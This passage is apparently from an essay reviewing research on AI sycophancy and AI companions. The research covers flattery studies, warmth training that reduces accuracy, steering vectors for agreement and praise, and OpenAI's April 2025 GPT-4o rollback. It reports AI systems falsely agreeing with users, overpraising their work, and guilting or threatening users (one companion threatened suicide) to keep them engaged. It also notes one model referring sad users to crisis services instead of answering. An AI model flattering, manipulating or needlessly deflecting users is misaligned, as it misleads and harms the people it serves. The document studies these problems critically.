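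The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper's own figures show that this gap is in percentage points, though Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean that models were 49% more likely to affirm them. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models' rates range from 77% to 94% and average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate. A rate 49% higher than 39% would be only 58%.

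The 49 seems to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of prompts, which are 48, 51 and 47. Only the first gap compares the models with a human rate that the study's design didn't fix. In the Reddit conflicts, the human rate is zero because the researchers picked posts that readers had condemned. For the harmful acts there were no human answers, so 47% is how often the models approved.

The 48-point gap also leaves out the answers that took no clear position, which were the majority. If we count every answer, people explicitly endorsed the user's action 12% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 39% for GPT-5. Reddit is also a harsh standard. One commenter told a person asking for advice, "You're deluded." A companion is more likely to replace a friend than a Reddit thread, and friends often take our side.

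Still, some of the models' answers are hard to defend. When one poster admitted to hanging rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

### After the AI takes a side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom readers had judged to be wrong in a conflict. In one conflict, a man tells his relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

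The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, when the AI took their side.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

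Willingness to repair the relationship included willingness to apologize, do something to make things better and change one's own behaviour. People also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. Three-quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in it, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one.

The flattering chatbot may have had this effect partly because it raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot did. A user who has spent half an hour on how hurt she feels, without considering why her sister was upset, has little reason to call her.

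In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", and the other half were neutral. The friendly tone made no significant difference to either outcome. This suggests that endorsement caused the harm, though one friendly message is a weak test of what months of affection would do.

The live experiment has a serious flaw, because it can't show whether the flattering chatbot left people less willing to apologize than they would have been on their own. It compared that chatbot with a critical one that had instructions to regard everyone's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Flattery may have made people stubborn, or the scolding may have made them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and they also had no group that talked to nobody.

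It's also unclear who was right in the live experiment. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and it isn't obviously good for them if a chatbot talks them into apologizing. This is less of a problem with the imagined conflicts, since readers had agreed on a verdict, but participants had no real relationship to lose in those.

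### Confidence without evidence

Flattery may also affect how people see themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about divisive political topics. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the first experiment was about gun control and used four chatbots. One had instructions to validate people's views, another had instructions to question them, and a third had no special instructions. The fourth chatted about cats and dogs.

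People who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views, while those who talked to the questioning ones became less so. The validating chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of a user whose AI tells her she is brilliant and kind. It shows that an AI can raise a person's opinion of herself within minutes, but not how long the effect lasts or whether she acts on it.

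In the third experiment, the researchers separated validation from facts. One-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes hardened, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. If the same is true of a family quarrel, telling a user "that sounds painful" is less dangerous than listing everything their sister has done wrong.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how selected facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their argument applies easily to the user's short story. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, and her companion shows her some passages from it. After each good passage, she should update as follows:

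new odds that it is excellent = old odds × (share of good passages in an excellent story ÷ share in an ordinary one)

If 80% of the passages in an excellent story are good, and 40% of those in an ordinary one, each good passage doubles the odds that her story is excellent. If she starts at even odds, three good passages raise them to 8 to 1, which makes her 89% sure. Her arithmetic is correct if the companion picked the passages at random. But if it looked for good ones, it could have found three in an ordinary story too, so they are no evidence that hers is excellent.

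Batista and Griffiths tested this idea by asking 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary GPT chatbot made people about as overconfident as one told to supply examples that fitted their guesses. People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule were about five times as likely to discover it. A number puzzle has little emotional pull, so the result suggests people can become overconfident without any compliments.

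### Whether people see through it

The user in the example goes wrong only because she assumes the quoted passages are typical of the story. If she knows that her companion always quotes the best passages, she will expect good ones no matter how ordinary the story is. The ratio is then 1, so her odds don't change.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, think people do discount flattery in roughly this way. They had 1,510 American adults each work on ten of 30 economics problems, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money or how large a tax bill would be. After saying which way they were leaning, people either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

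The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. But among people who used it, the gap between those who leaned opposite ways was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. If the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap would have been larger. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected a larger gap.

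The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than deciding alone. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, though some models with special instructions did have an effect.

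This study is good evidence that conversations with a somewhat flattering AI don't always make people more extreme, and it included a no-conversation group, which Cheng's experiments lacked. But I would be wrong to extend its findings to the sister.

The chatbot could offer useful facts about taxes and investments, and over a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. A companion, however, has only the user's account of a family quarrel. A companion instructed to be adoring may also resemble the more sycophantic chatbot or be far more sycophantic.

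People may also struggle to discount flattery. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered validating chatbots unbiased and questioning ones highly biased. In Cheng's experiments, 7% of people who encountered a flattering AI spontaneously described it as objective or fair, about the same as the 8% of those who encountered a critical one. Experience may help, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to it.

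### Why flattery pays

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to fix the problem. Their participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They also trusted the flattering AI more and, in the live experiment, were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

This creates a trap for a company, because training on user ratings already tends to favour flattering answers. If the company then compares two versions of the companion by how many users return, the more flattering version may win again, and neither measure includes the sister's opinion.

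Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the trap has limits. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were if anything less keen to use it again. The researchers also sent standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which also suggests that users will tolerate only so much flattery.

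The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng compared an AI that took people's side with one that condemned them, so it's not surprising that people preferred the first. Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with more. People may like a moderate amount best, in which case ratings would keep flattery at that level rather than push it higher. But many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants earned money for good decisions, which gave them a reason to want useful advice. Someone who opens a companion app after a quarrel may want something else.

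A company can also lose its users' trust once they notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who lost motivation and began to doubt their own work when they realized that ChatGPT's praise had been flattery. Some complained that its feedback meant nothing if it would validate any position. Others valued the validation and credited it with improving their mental health.

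### Assistants and companions

Defenders of admiring companions can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested endorsement, not admiration. Cheng's chatbots told people that they had acted well, and Conlon and Schwardmann's supported people's decisions. Rathje's experiments affected people's opinions of themselves, but mainly through conversations about politics. None of these experiments tested a companion that is fond of its user, thinks she could become a fine writer and tells her that she was unfair to her sister. The evidence against endorsement therefore gives no reason to remove a companion's steady liking for its user or its confidence in what she could become.

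The experiments also used general assistants or chatbots built for the study, and most participants talked to them for only minutes. A companion's endorsement could be more harmful, because the user trusts the companion and hears from it every day. It could also be less harmful. In one of Cheng's experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and users may not expect an AI boyfriend to be any more objective than a human one.

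Some evidence suggests that AI companions affirm their users heavily. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots consistently affirmed users and mirrored their emotions, expressing sadness or joy when users did. But people post the exchanges they find striking, the typical screenshot showed only about five messages, and the models behind these apps have since changed. The study also can't show how the affirmation affected users.

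### Affection that makes it hard to leave

A company can use a companion's affection to keep users even if the companion never praises them. De Freitas and colleagues, whose loneliness experiments are among the best evidence in favour of companions, also found that when users say goodbye, many companion apps try to make them feel guilty or tease them with a hint of something they will miss. These replies kept people talking longer, but mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so time spent in the app is a poor measure of how much good it does.

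Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, some of whom still were. Most participants also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers didn't have to rely on memory alone. The companions coaxed people into talking longer, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some begged for love or started sexual exchanges that the user didn't want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

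These cases show what companions sometimes do, but not how often they do it. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and approached people who had already written publicly about their experiences, which probably favoured dramatic stories. Readers also can't tell from a chat log whether a company planned a threat of this kind or the model reproduced it from the many stories about desperate lovers in its training data, though the user has to deal with the threat in either case.

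A user can feel trapped without being threatened. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but stopped talking to it for a day, troubled by what would happen to it if the conversations ended for good. Other Replika users have reported guilt and shame about deleting their accounts.

A companion that says it will suffer if the user leaves makes its goodwill depend on her staying, which is the opposite of steady liking. Flattery can put similar pressure on her by making her feel she must remain admirable. A companion that likes her unconditionally could just say "have a good evening" when she leaves.

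Muldoon and Parke argue, in Chen and Hiniker's summary, that companies use glamorized language and hypersexualized avatars to make chatbots more attractive, which may let the companies manipulate users into staying longer or buying more. On this argument, a company that sells companionship does best when its customers keep needing it. If a user makes up with her sister and they start spending their evenings together, the company may lose a subscriber even though the user is better off.

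How much a company gains from manipulating its users depends on how it charges. A company that sells advertising or virtual gifts gains from every extra hour of use. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each message, so it would rather have a user who talks for ten minutes a day and stays subscribed for years. But it still loses revenue when that user no longer needs a companion.

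### Liking without friction

Knox and colleagues suggest that unconditional amiability could harm a user even if the companion never flatters or agrees with her. Friends and relatives get tired, take offence and sometimes need an apology. She has no such friction with a companion that likes her whatever she does. She may get used to that and become less tolerant of friction with people, so that her sister's ordinary irritation starts to seem outrageous.

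If this is right, it counts against the view that steady liking is the safe kind of favourable treatment. But it is untested, and Knox and colleagues present the causal links in their paper as speculative proposals for others to test. They also count a companion as harmful if its user is worse off than she would have been with a better-designed one, even if she is better off than with no companion. By that standard, a companion could relieve a user's loneliness and still harm her by making her impatient with her family.

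The closest evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying, much as Knox and colleagues would predict, but they varied how readily the AI agreed with people, not how steadily it liked them. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano found no clear change in people's social health, but neither lasted long enough to rule out a slow change in how much irritation people tolerate.

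Everyday experience also gives some reason for doubt. Many people have a dog or a grandmother who is always delighted to see them, and this doesn't seem to make them enjoy other people less. An AI companion differs mainly in how much attention it can give. It can talk for hours every night, answers in sentences, and needs no care in return.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing two equally honest companions, one that is always pleased to see the user and one that sometimes takes offence, and measuring months later how patiently each group of users deals with relatives, such as a sister. The second companion would need careful design, because if it sulked whenever a user logged off, it would have the fault that Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described.

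## Whether a model can be warm without being sycophantic

A company can build a companion like Neff and Karney's ideal spouse only if it can make a language model warm without making it agree with false claims. Some evidence suggests this is difficult.

### Training models to be warmer

The main evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a separate study from Ibrahim's experiments on how sycophantic AI affects human relationships. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write like a trusted friend, while leaving every fact unchanged. The instructions appear in the preprint *Training language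 models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. Finally, the researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all of which had clear answers.

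The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the smallest increase on trivia (4.9 points) and the largest on medicine (8.6). The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are larger than the average for any of the four tests.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user was deferential. The sadness result is worrying for AI companions because users often confide in them when sad.

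The researchers tested for sycophancy by adding a user's wrong belief to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. But the gap was already 6.8 points when users stated no belief and expressed no emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points came from the warm models giving in to users more often. The rest was ordinary inaccuracy, which is also bad for users but isn't sycophancy.

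### Whether warmth caused the errors

Retraining a model on almost anything can damage what it already does well. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so retraining alone did not seem to explain the warm models' errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

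Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the comparison should instead be with models trained on the same kind of conversations with the replies left unchanged. They ran this comparison on three small models, using about ten times as many conversations. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

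| Test | Trained on ordinary replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on ordinary replies made the models worse by about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues think this happened because the training conversations, whatever their tone, were too unlike the test questions.

The two studies may both be right, because they tested different models. All of Shi's models had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the only model in Ibrahim's study that lost general knowledge was also that small. Small models may forget facts after any retraining, while larger ones may lose accuracy mainly when the retraining makes them warmer. Ibrahim's cold models were all larger, but they aren't a perfectly neutral comparison, because a cold style might itself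 improve accuracy. Training large models on the unaltered replies would help settle this, but neither study did so.

Shi's results also provide little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. The original models already gave the answer the user favoured about 95% of the time on the study's sycophancy test, which left little room for an increase.

Some of Shi's other results suggest that constant warmth does make models less honest. One experiment compared models trained on two versions of a smaller set of examples, which resembled the test questions. One version was warm throughout. The other varied the tone, with direct replies about mathematics, professional ones about medicine, warm ones for emotional support, and firm ones where the question invited the model to agree with the user. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the models trained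 on varied tones were more honest than the always-warm ones by 7, 15 and 29 points. The replies may have differed in content as well as tone, though, so warmth may not explain the whole gap. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, rewarding empathy directly also made it less honest and worse at recalling facts.

The two studies also differ on emotional users. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, models became slightly less sycophantic but usually did worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. A companion can therefore fail a sad user by being too cautious as well as by agreeing with them.

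The content of the warm examples probably matters too. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on conversations in which disagreeable users received kind, calming replies. The models became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests.

A model can also become sycophantic without any training for warmth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless.

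### Praise and agreement inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether its sycophantic habits are connected. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find how a model represents a behaviour, researchers collect examples with and without it, and subtract one average from the other:

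direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

The result is a direction in the sense that an arrow on a map is one, except that it has thousands of dimensions instead of two. Researchers can then steer the model by adding some of that direction while it is writing an answer:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Steering with a positive strength should produce more of the behaviour, and steering with a negative strength should produce less. If two behaviours share a mechanism, steering one should also change the other.

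Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used this method on sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that replies "You are brilliant" and accepts the 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If the user had said 6, accepting it would be genuine agreement. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

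In the main model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 30 billion parameters, genuine and sycophantic agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from about .99 in those layers to about .07 by the 25th. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, while later ones seem to distinguish agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a mistaken one. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout the layers.

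The table shows what happened when the researchers steered one behaviour at a time, in percentage points averaged over the model's layers.

| Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

Two smaller models showed the same pattern, though less clearly in one. In the small Llama model, steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

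If these results apply to companions, a companion that no longer calls users brilliant may still take their side in every quarrel. But a company could reduce false agreement without making the companion reluctant to agree when the user is right.

But the researchers had inserted the praise into answers to simple questions and had no realistic test of flattery. They also didn't look for a direction for affection, so the study doesn't show whether steady affection is separate from false agreement.

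Research at Anthropic bears more directly on affection and is less encouraging. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes experiments on directions for emotions in the company's model Claude. Those for emotions such as loving, happy and calm were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher.

This is compatible with what Vennemeyer and colleagues found, because praise and agreement could be separate and still both depend partly on affection. It also doesn't rule out a warm and honest model. Anthropic's researchers turned down positive emotion and saw sycophancy fall, but a designer would want to turn down false agreement and check whether the model stays affectionate.

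### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic in an update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was partly meant to make the model's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

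OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made its model more sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and included more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

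OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it.

The company added new instructions to the model late on Sunday, 27 April. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality block a release, even when users liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

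OpenAI changed several things at once and mainly blames the way it combined its training scores, so this episode is weak evidence that friendliness makes models sycophantic, though some people interpret it that way. OpenAI's account is itself limited because it is an early assessment by the company responsible.

Later that year, OpenAI made GPT-5, a newer model, warmer because users had found it too formal. The company said its internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. If so, a model that millions of people use can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic. But the added warmth included remarks such as "Good question" and "Great start", which rate what the user wrote. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* fairly objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how such praise differs from sycophancy.

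### How much models flatter in 2026

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often newer models praise people too much. Their measure is roughly:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is and how much one would expect of them. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does. The researchers fitted the measure to their own judgments of 1,000 replies, then checked it against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers. Given one reply that a teacher considered excessive and one that she didn't, the measure would rank them correctly about 84% of the time.

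By this measure, 12.0% of replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, as did 15.1% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 29.0% from a Qwen model and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Claude overpraised 0.3% of answers to chemistry questions but 41.9% of answers about moral problems. GPT-5.4 overpraised 53.9% of the answers about moral problems, and DeepSeek 67.7%. A user's quarrel with her sister is also a moral problem, and her short story, like a moral argument, can't be checked against a correct answer.

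The models mostly overrated what users had written rather than the users themselves, often describing ordinary remarks as unusually insightful. When a user playing a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". Adding "What do you think?" raised the rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen.

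Praise also depended little on merit. The researchers sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. The top group deserved about 200 times as much as the bottom group, but average praise varied only about fourfold across the groups. If the model treats fiction the same way, a user will get similar praise for her best and worst stories.

These figures come from short exchanges with general assistants, so a companion instructed to be adoring could score much higher. The researchers tested one version of each model, so the figures don't show whether models are becoming less sycophantic. They also don't show whether a model that flatters less is colder, because the researchers did not measure warmth.

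### A tendency or a necessary link

Training can make a model both warmer and less sycophantic, so warmth does not necessarily bring false agreement with it. One of Shi's models is a modest example. After training with a varied tone, the small Llama model scored higher on all six of the study's main measures of empathy, and the share of its answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. But it still gave in about nine times out of ten, and its score on the honesty test fell from 50% to 42%, so it is far from a companion that a user could rely on.

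The strength of the link also seems to depend on how a company makes its model warm. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, the drops in accuracy were usually smaller and less consistent. But one model's accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs. So a company that writes an affectionate persona for its model without retraining it can't assume the model will stay honest.

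The evidence suggests that common ways of making models warm tend to make at least some of them less accurate and more agreeable, but that warmth need not have these effects. Ibrahim and colleagues plausibly suggest that because people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn these habits too. Human raters may strengthen the habits by preferring warm answers to correct ones.

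The warm replies in Ibrahim's study also combined several kinds of favourable treatment, because GPT-4o had instructions to sound like a friend, reassure users and validate their feelings. A model trained only to show steady liking might lose less accuracy, but the study didn't separate liking from reassurance and validation.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. For the user with the short story, an example might be "I always like reading your stories, and the ending of this one doesn't work yet."

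## Whether praise from an AI can mean what a partner's praise means

Suppose an AI companion tells its user, "I always like reading your stories, and the ending of this one doesn't work yet." If a friend said this, the user would learn that somebody enjoys her stories. It is less clear what she learns when the companion says it. Most of the evidence on idealization comes from couples, and it applies to her only if admiration works through something that a companion can supply.

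### What a partner's admiration rests on

Murray's participants rated their partners privately, so if Hillary's high opinion of Bill made him happier, it presumably did so through what she said and did around him. At least five features of her position could have contributed to this effect.

| Feature of Hillary's admiration | What it could do for Bill |
|---|---|
| She believes what she says | He learns that somebody thinks well of him |
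| She chose him over other people | He learns that he compares well with them |
| She knows him from a shared life | Her praise fits him, so he can't easily dismiss it |
| She has something to lose if she is wrong | He can trust that she doesn't praise carelessly |
| She stays with him through conflict | He learns that she has seen his faults and accepts them |

The couples studies didn't separate these features, so what follows about companions is reasoning rather than a finding.

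In *This Endless Space between the Words*, the philosopher Troy Jollimore (2015) examines the first feature, belief, through the film *Her*, in which a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with an operating system called Samantha. Jollimore imagines a lover who pretends to have feelings so well that her partner never notices and enjoys the relationship as much as if she loved him. Jollimore thinks the relationship would still lack something extremely important. Theodore wants not only to feel less lonely, but to feel that way because he really isn't alone. David Levy, whose book on love with robots Jollimore criticizes, in effect replies that a robot that behaves as though it cares can provide the same emotional benefits. Levy may be right about how the user feels, but Jollimore is asking whether her companion really cares about her, as she believes.

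Jollimore thinks nobody can tell whether a system like Samantha feels anything, so he recommends treating such a system decently but not falling in love with it.

If a companion believes nothing, its user loses the good of being well thought of, but its praise could still inform her. A thermometer has no beliefs about the weather, yet it is useful because its reading rises with the temperature. A companion's praise could be useful in the same way if it rose and fell with the quality of her stories. Vennemeyer's measurements suggest that praise from current models is a poor guide to quality, because GPT-5.4's praise varied far less than the merit of what users had written.

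A companion also doesn't choose its user. Samantha reveals that she is talking to 8,316 other people and has fallen in love with 641 of them, but insists that this doesn't make her love Theodore less. Jollimore answers that lovers want a large share of a partner's attention, not just enough of it. A real companion may do better here, since the model can process each conversation separately. But it would have greeted anyone who installed the app just as warmly, so its affection isn't evidence that the user compares well with other people. This matters most in romance, since grandchildren don't value their grandmother's affection any less because she didn't choose them.

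Companions come closer to spouses in what they know. One that saves notes may remember more of what the user has said than a husband would. But it has only her account of events. If it calls her patient, she can tell herself that it would think differently if it had seen her quarrel with her sister. She also usually knows much less about the companion than it knows about her. In the film *Her*, Samantha reads Theodore's emails, while he doesn't know how she spends most of her time.

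The fourth feature is having something to lose. If Hillary thinks Bill is reliable and he isn't, she will be left waiting outside the station in the rain. That gives her a reason to judge him carefully and him a reason to take her judgment seriously. A companion loses nothing if its user turns out to have less talent than it said. The company may lose a subscriber if the companion is too blunt, which encourages overpraise. But having nothing to lose could also make criticism easier. A husband who dislikes the ending of the story may hesitate to say so because he lives with its author. A companion could criticize it without that worry, if the company allowed it to.

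Finally, a wife who stays after a bad year has had chances to leave, so her staying suggests that she has weighed her husband's faults and still values him. Knox and colleagues point out that bonds with AI companions have no natural endpoint. If a companion can't leave, its staying doesn't show that it has weighed its user's faults. The user loses that reassurance, though she still has something to talk to after a quarrel. Staying also gives a spouse time to act on a good opinion. In an example from the Michelangelo research, John steers a dinner-party conversation towards one of Mary's best stories. A companion could help Mary rehearse the story, but it wouldn't be at the party to steer the conversation.

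Most of the benefits that a companion can't provide depend on what praise shows about the person giving it. But Bill may also have benefited from coming to share Hillary's view of him, which depends on whether he was persuaded. A companion might persuade a user even if it has no opinion of her.

### Whether friends owe each other favourable beliefs

If a companion should behave like a good friend, it matters whether good friends should think better of each other than the evidence warrants. The philosophers Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud have argued that they sometimes should. In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, Kawall (2013) sets out their main examples and then argues against them.

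Keller's example resembles the case of the user with the short story. Rebecca is about to read her poetry at a café, and her friend Eric has agreed to come. Eric has never read her poems, but he is a regular there and has found most of the poetry bad. Keller thinks a good friend would not expect Rebecca's poems to be awful, though he would expect a stranger's to be. During the reading, Eric should look for strengths and play down weaknesses. He may end up believing the poems are quite good when he would not have thought so if a stranger had read them.

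In Stroud's example, someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and then never returned their calls, knowing this would break their heart. Stroud thinks you should question the story more closely than you would a story about a stranger, and try harder to find a better explanation of Sam's conduct.

Neither Keller nor Stroud wants friends to ignore the facts. Eric may listen as sympathetically as he can and still decide the poems are no good. So they mainly defend charitable interpretation, and give less support to telling every friend that her work is superb.

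In *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, Keller (2018) argues that friendship helps us cope with not being fully virtuous. A perfectly self-assured poet might not need a friend to believe in her, but a less confident one may. Many people seem to expect this kind of belief from friends. In studies cited in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (Soter, 2025), participants said that a close friend should believe better of someone than the participants themselves thought the evidence allowed.

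Kawall replies that Eric can be a good friend without biasing his beliefs. He can pay closer attention to the strengths of Rebecca's poems and so learn true things about them that he would miss in a stranger's. But if he would notice five strengths and five faults in a stranger's poem, and ten strengths and no faults in the same poem by Rebecca, his overall opinion will be wrong even if every observation is right. Kawall also thinks hope and encouragement can do what Keller and Stroud want biased belief to do. Eric can expect the reading to go badly, hope it goes well, and turn up to support her.

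Biased beliefs can also make someone a worse friend. If Eric interprets all of Rebecca's setbacks favourably, he may not notice that she is struggling and needs help. And if she discovers that his admiration came from bias, she may be touched, but his admiration will no longer reassure her about her poems. Kawall quotes Adam Smith, who wrote that a man who applauds us for things we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person".

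In *Love's Vision*, Jollimore takes a middle position, describing love as a way of seeing someone with charitable attention. According to Milligan's review, also titled *Love's Vision*, Jollimore thinks lovers respond to value that is really there rather than projecting it. On this view, Hillary sees merits in Bill that others overlook, whereas Murray thinks she partly constructs them.

Soter proposes that friends owe each other acceptance rather than belief. In her example, Mateo has good evidence that his best friend, Shelby, cheated on a statistics exam. He can't simply decide to believe that she is innocent, but he can stop his suspicion from guiding what he says, dwells on and plans, much as an angry person can avoid acting on anger. Soter stresses that this kind of acceptance takes continuing effort.

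If friends owe each other favourable beliefs, a companion without beliefs can offer only favourable words. Keller, as Soter quotes him, says that people want a friend who is on their side, "not one who's good at faking it". Partiality also requires treating some people more favourably than others. Eric listens to Rebecca more kindly than to strangers, but a companion that is equally kind to every user applies a lenient standard to all of them and isn't partial to any. Acceptance raises a similar problem if it takes a companion no effort, because Shelby may value Mateo's loyalty partly for the effort it takes him.

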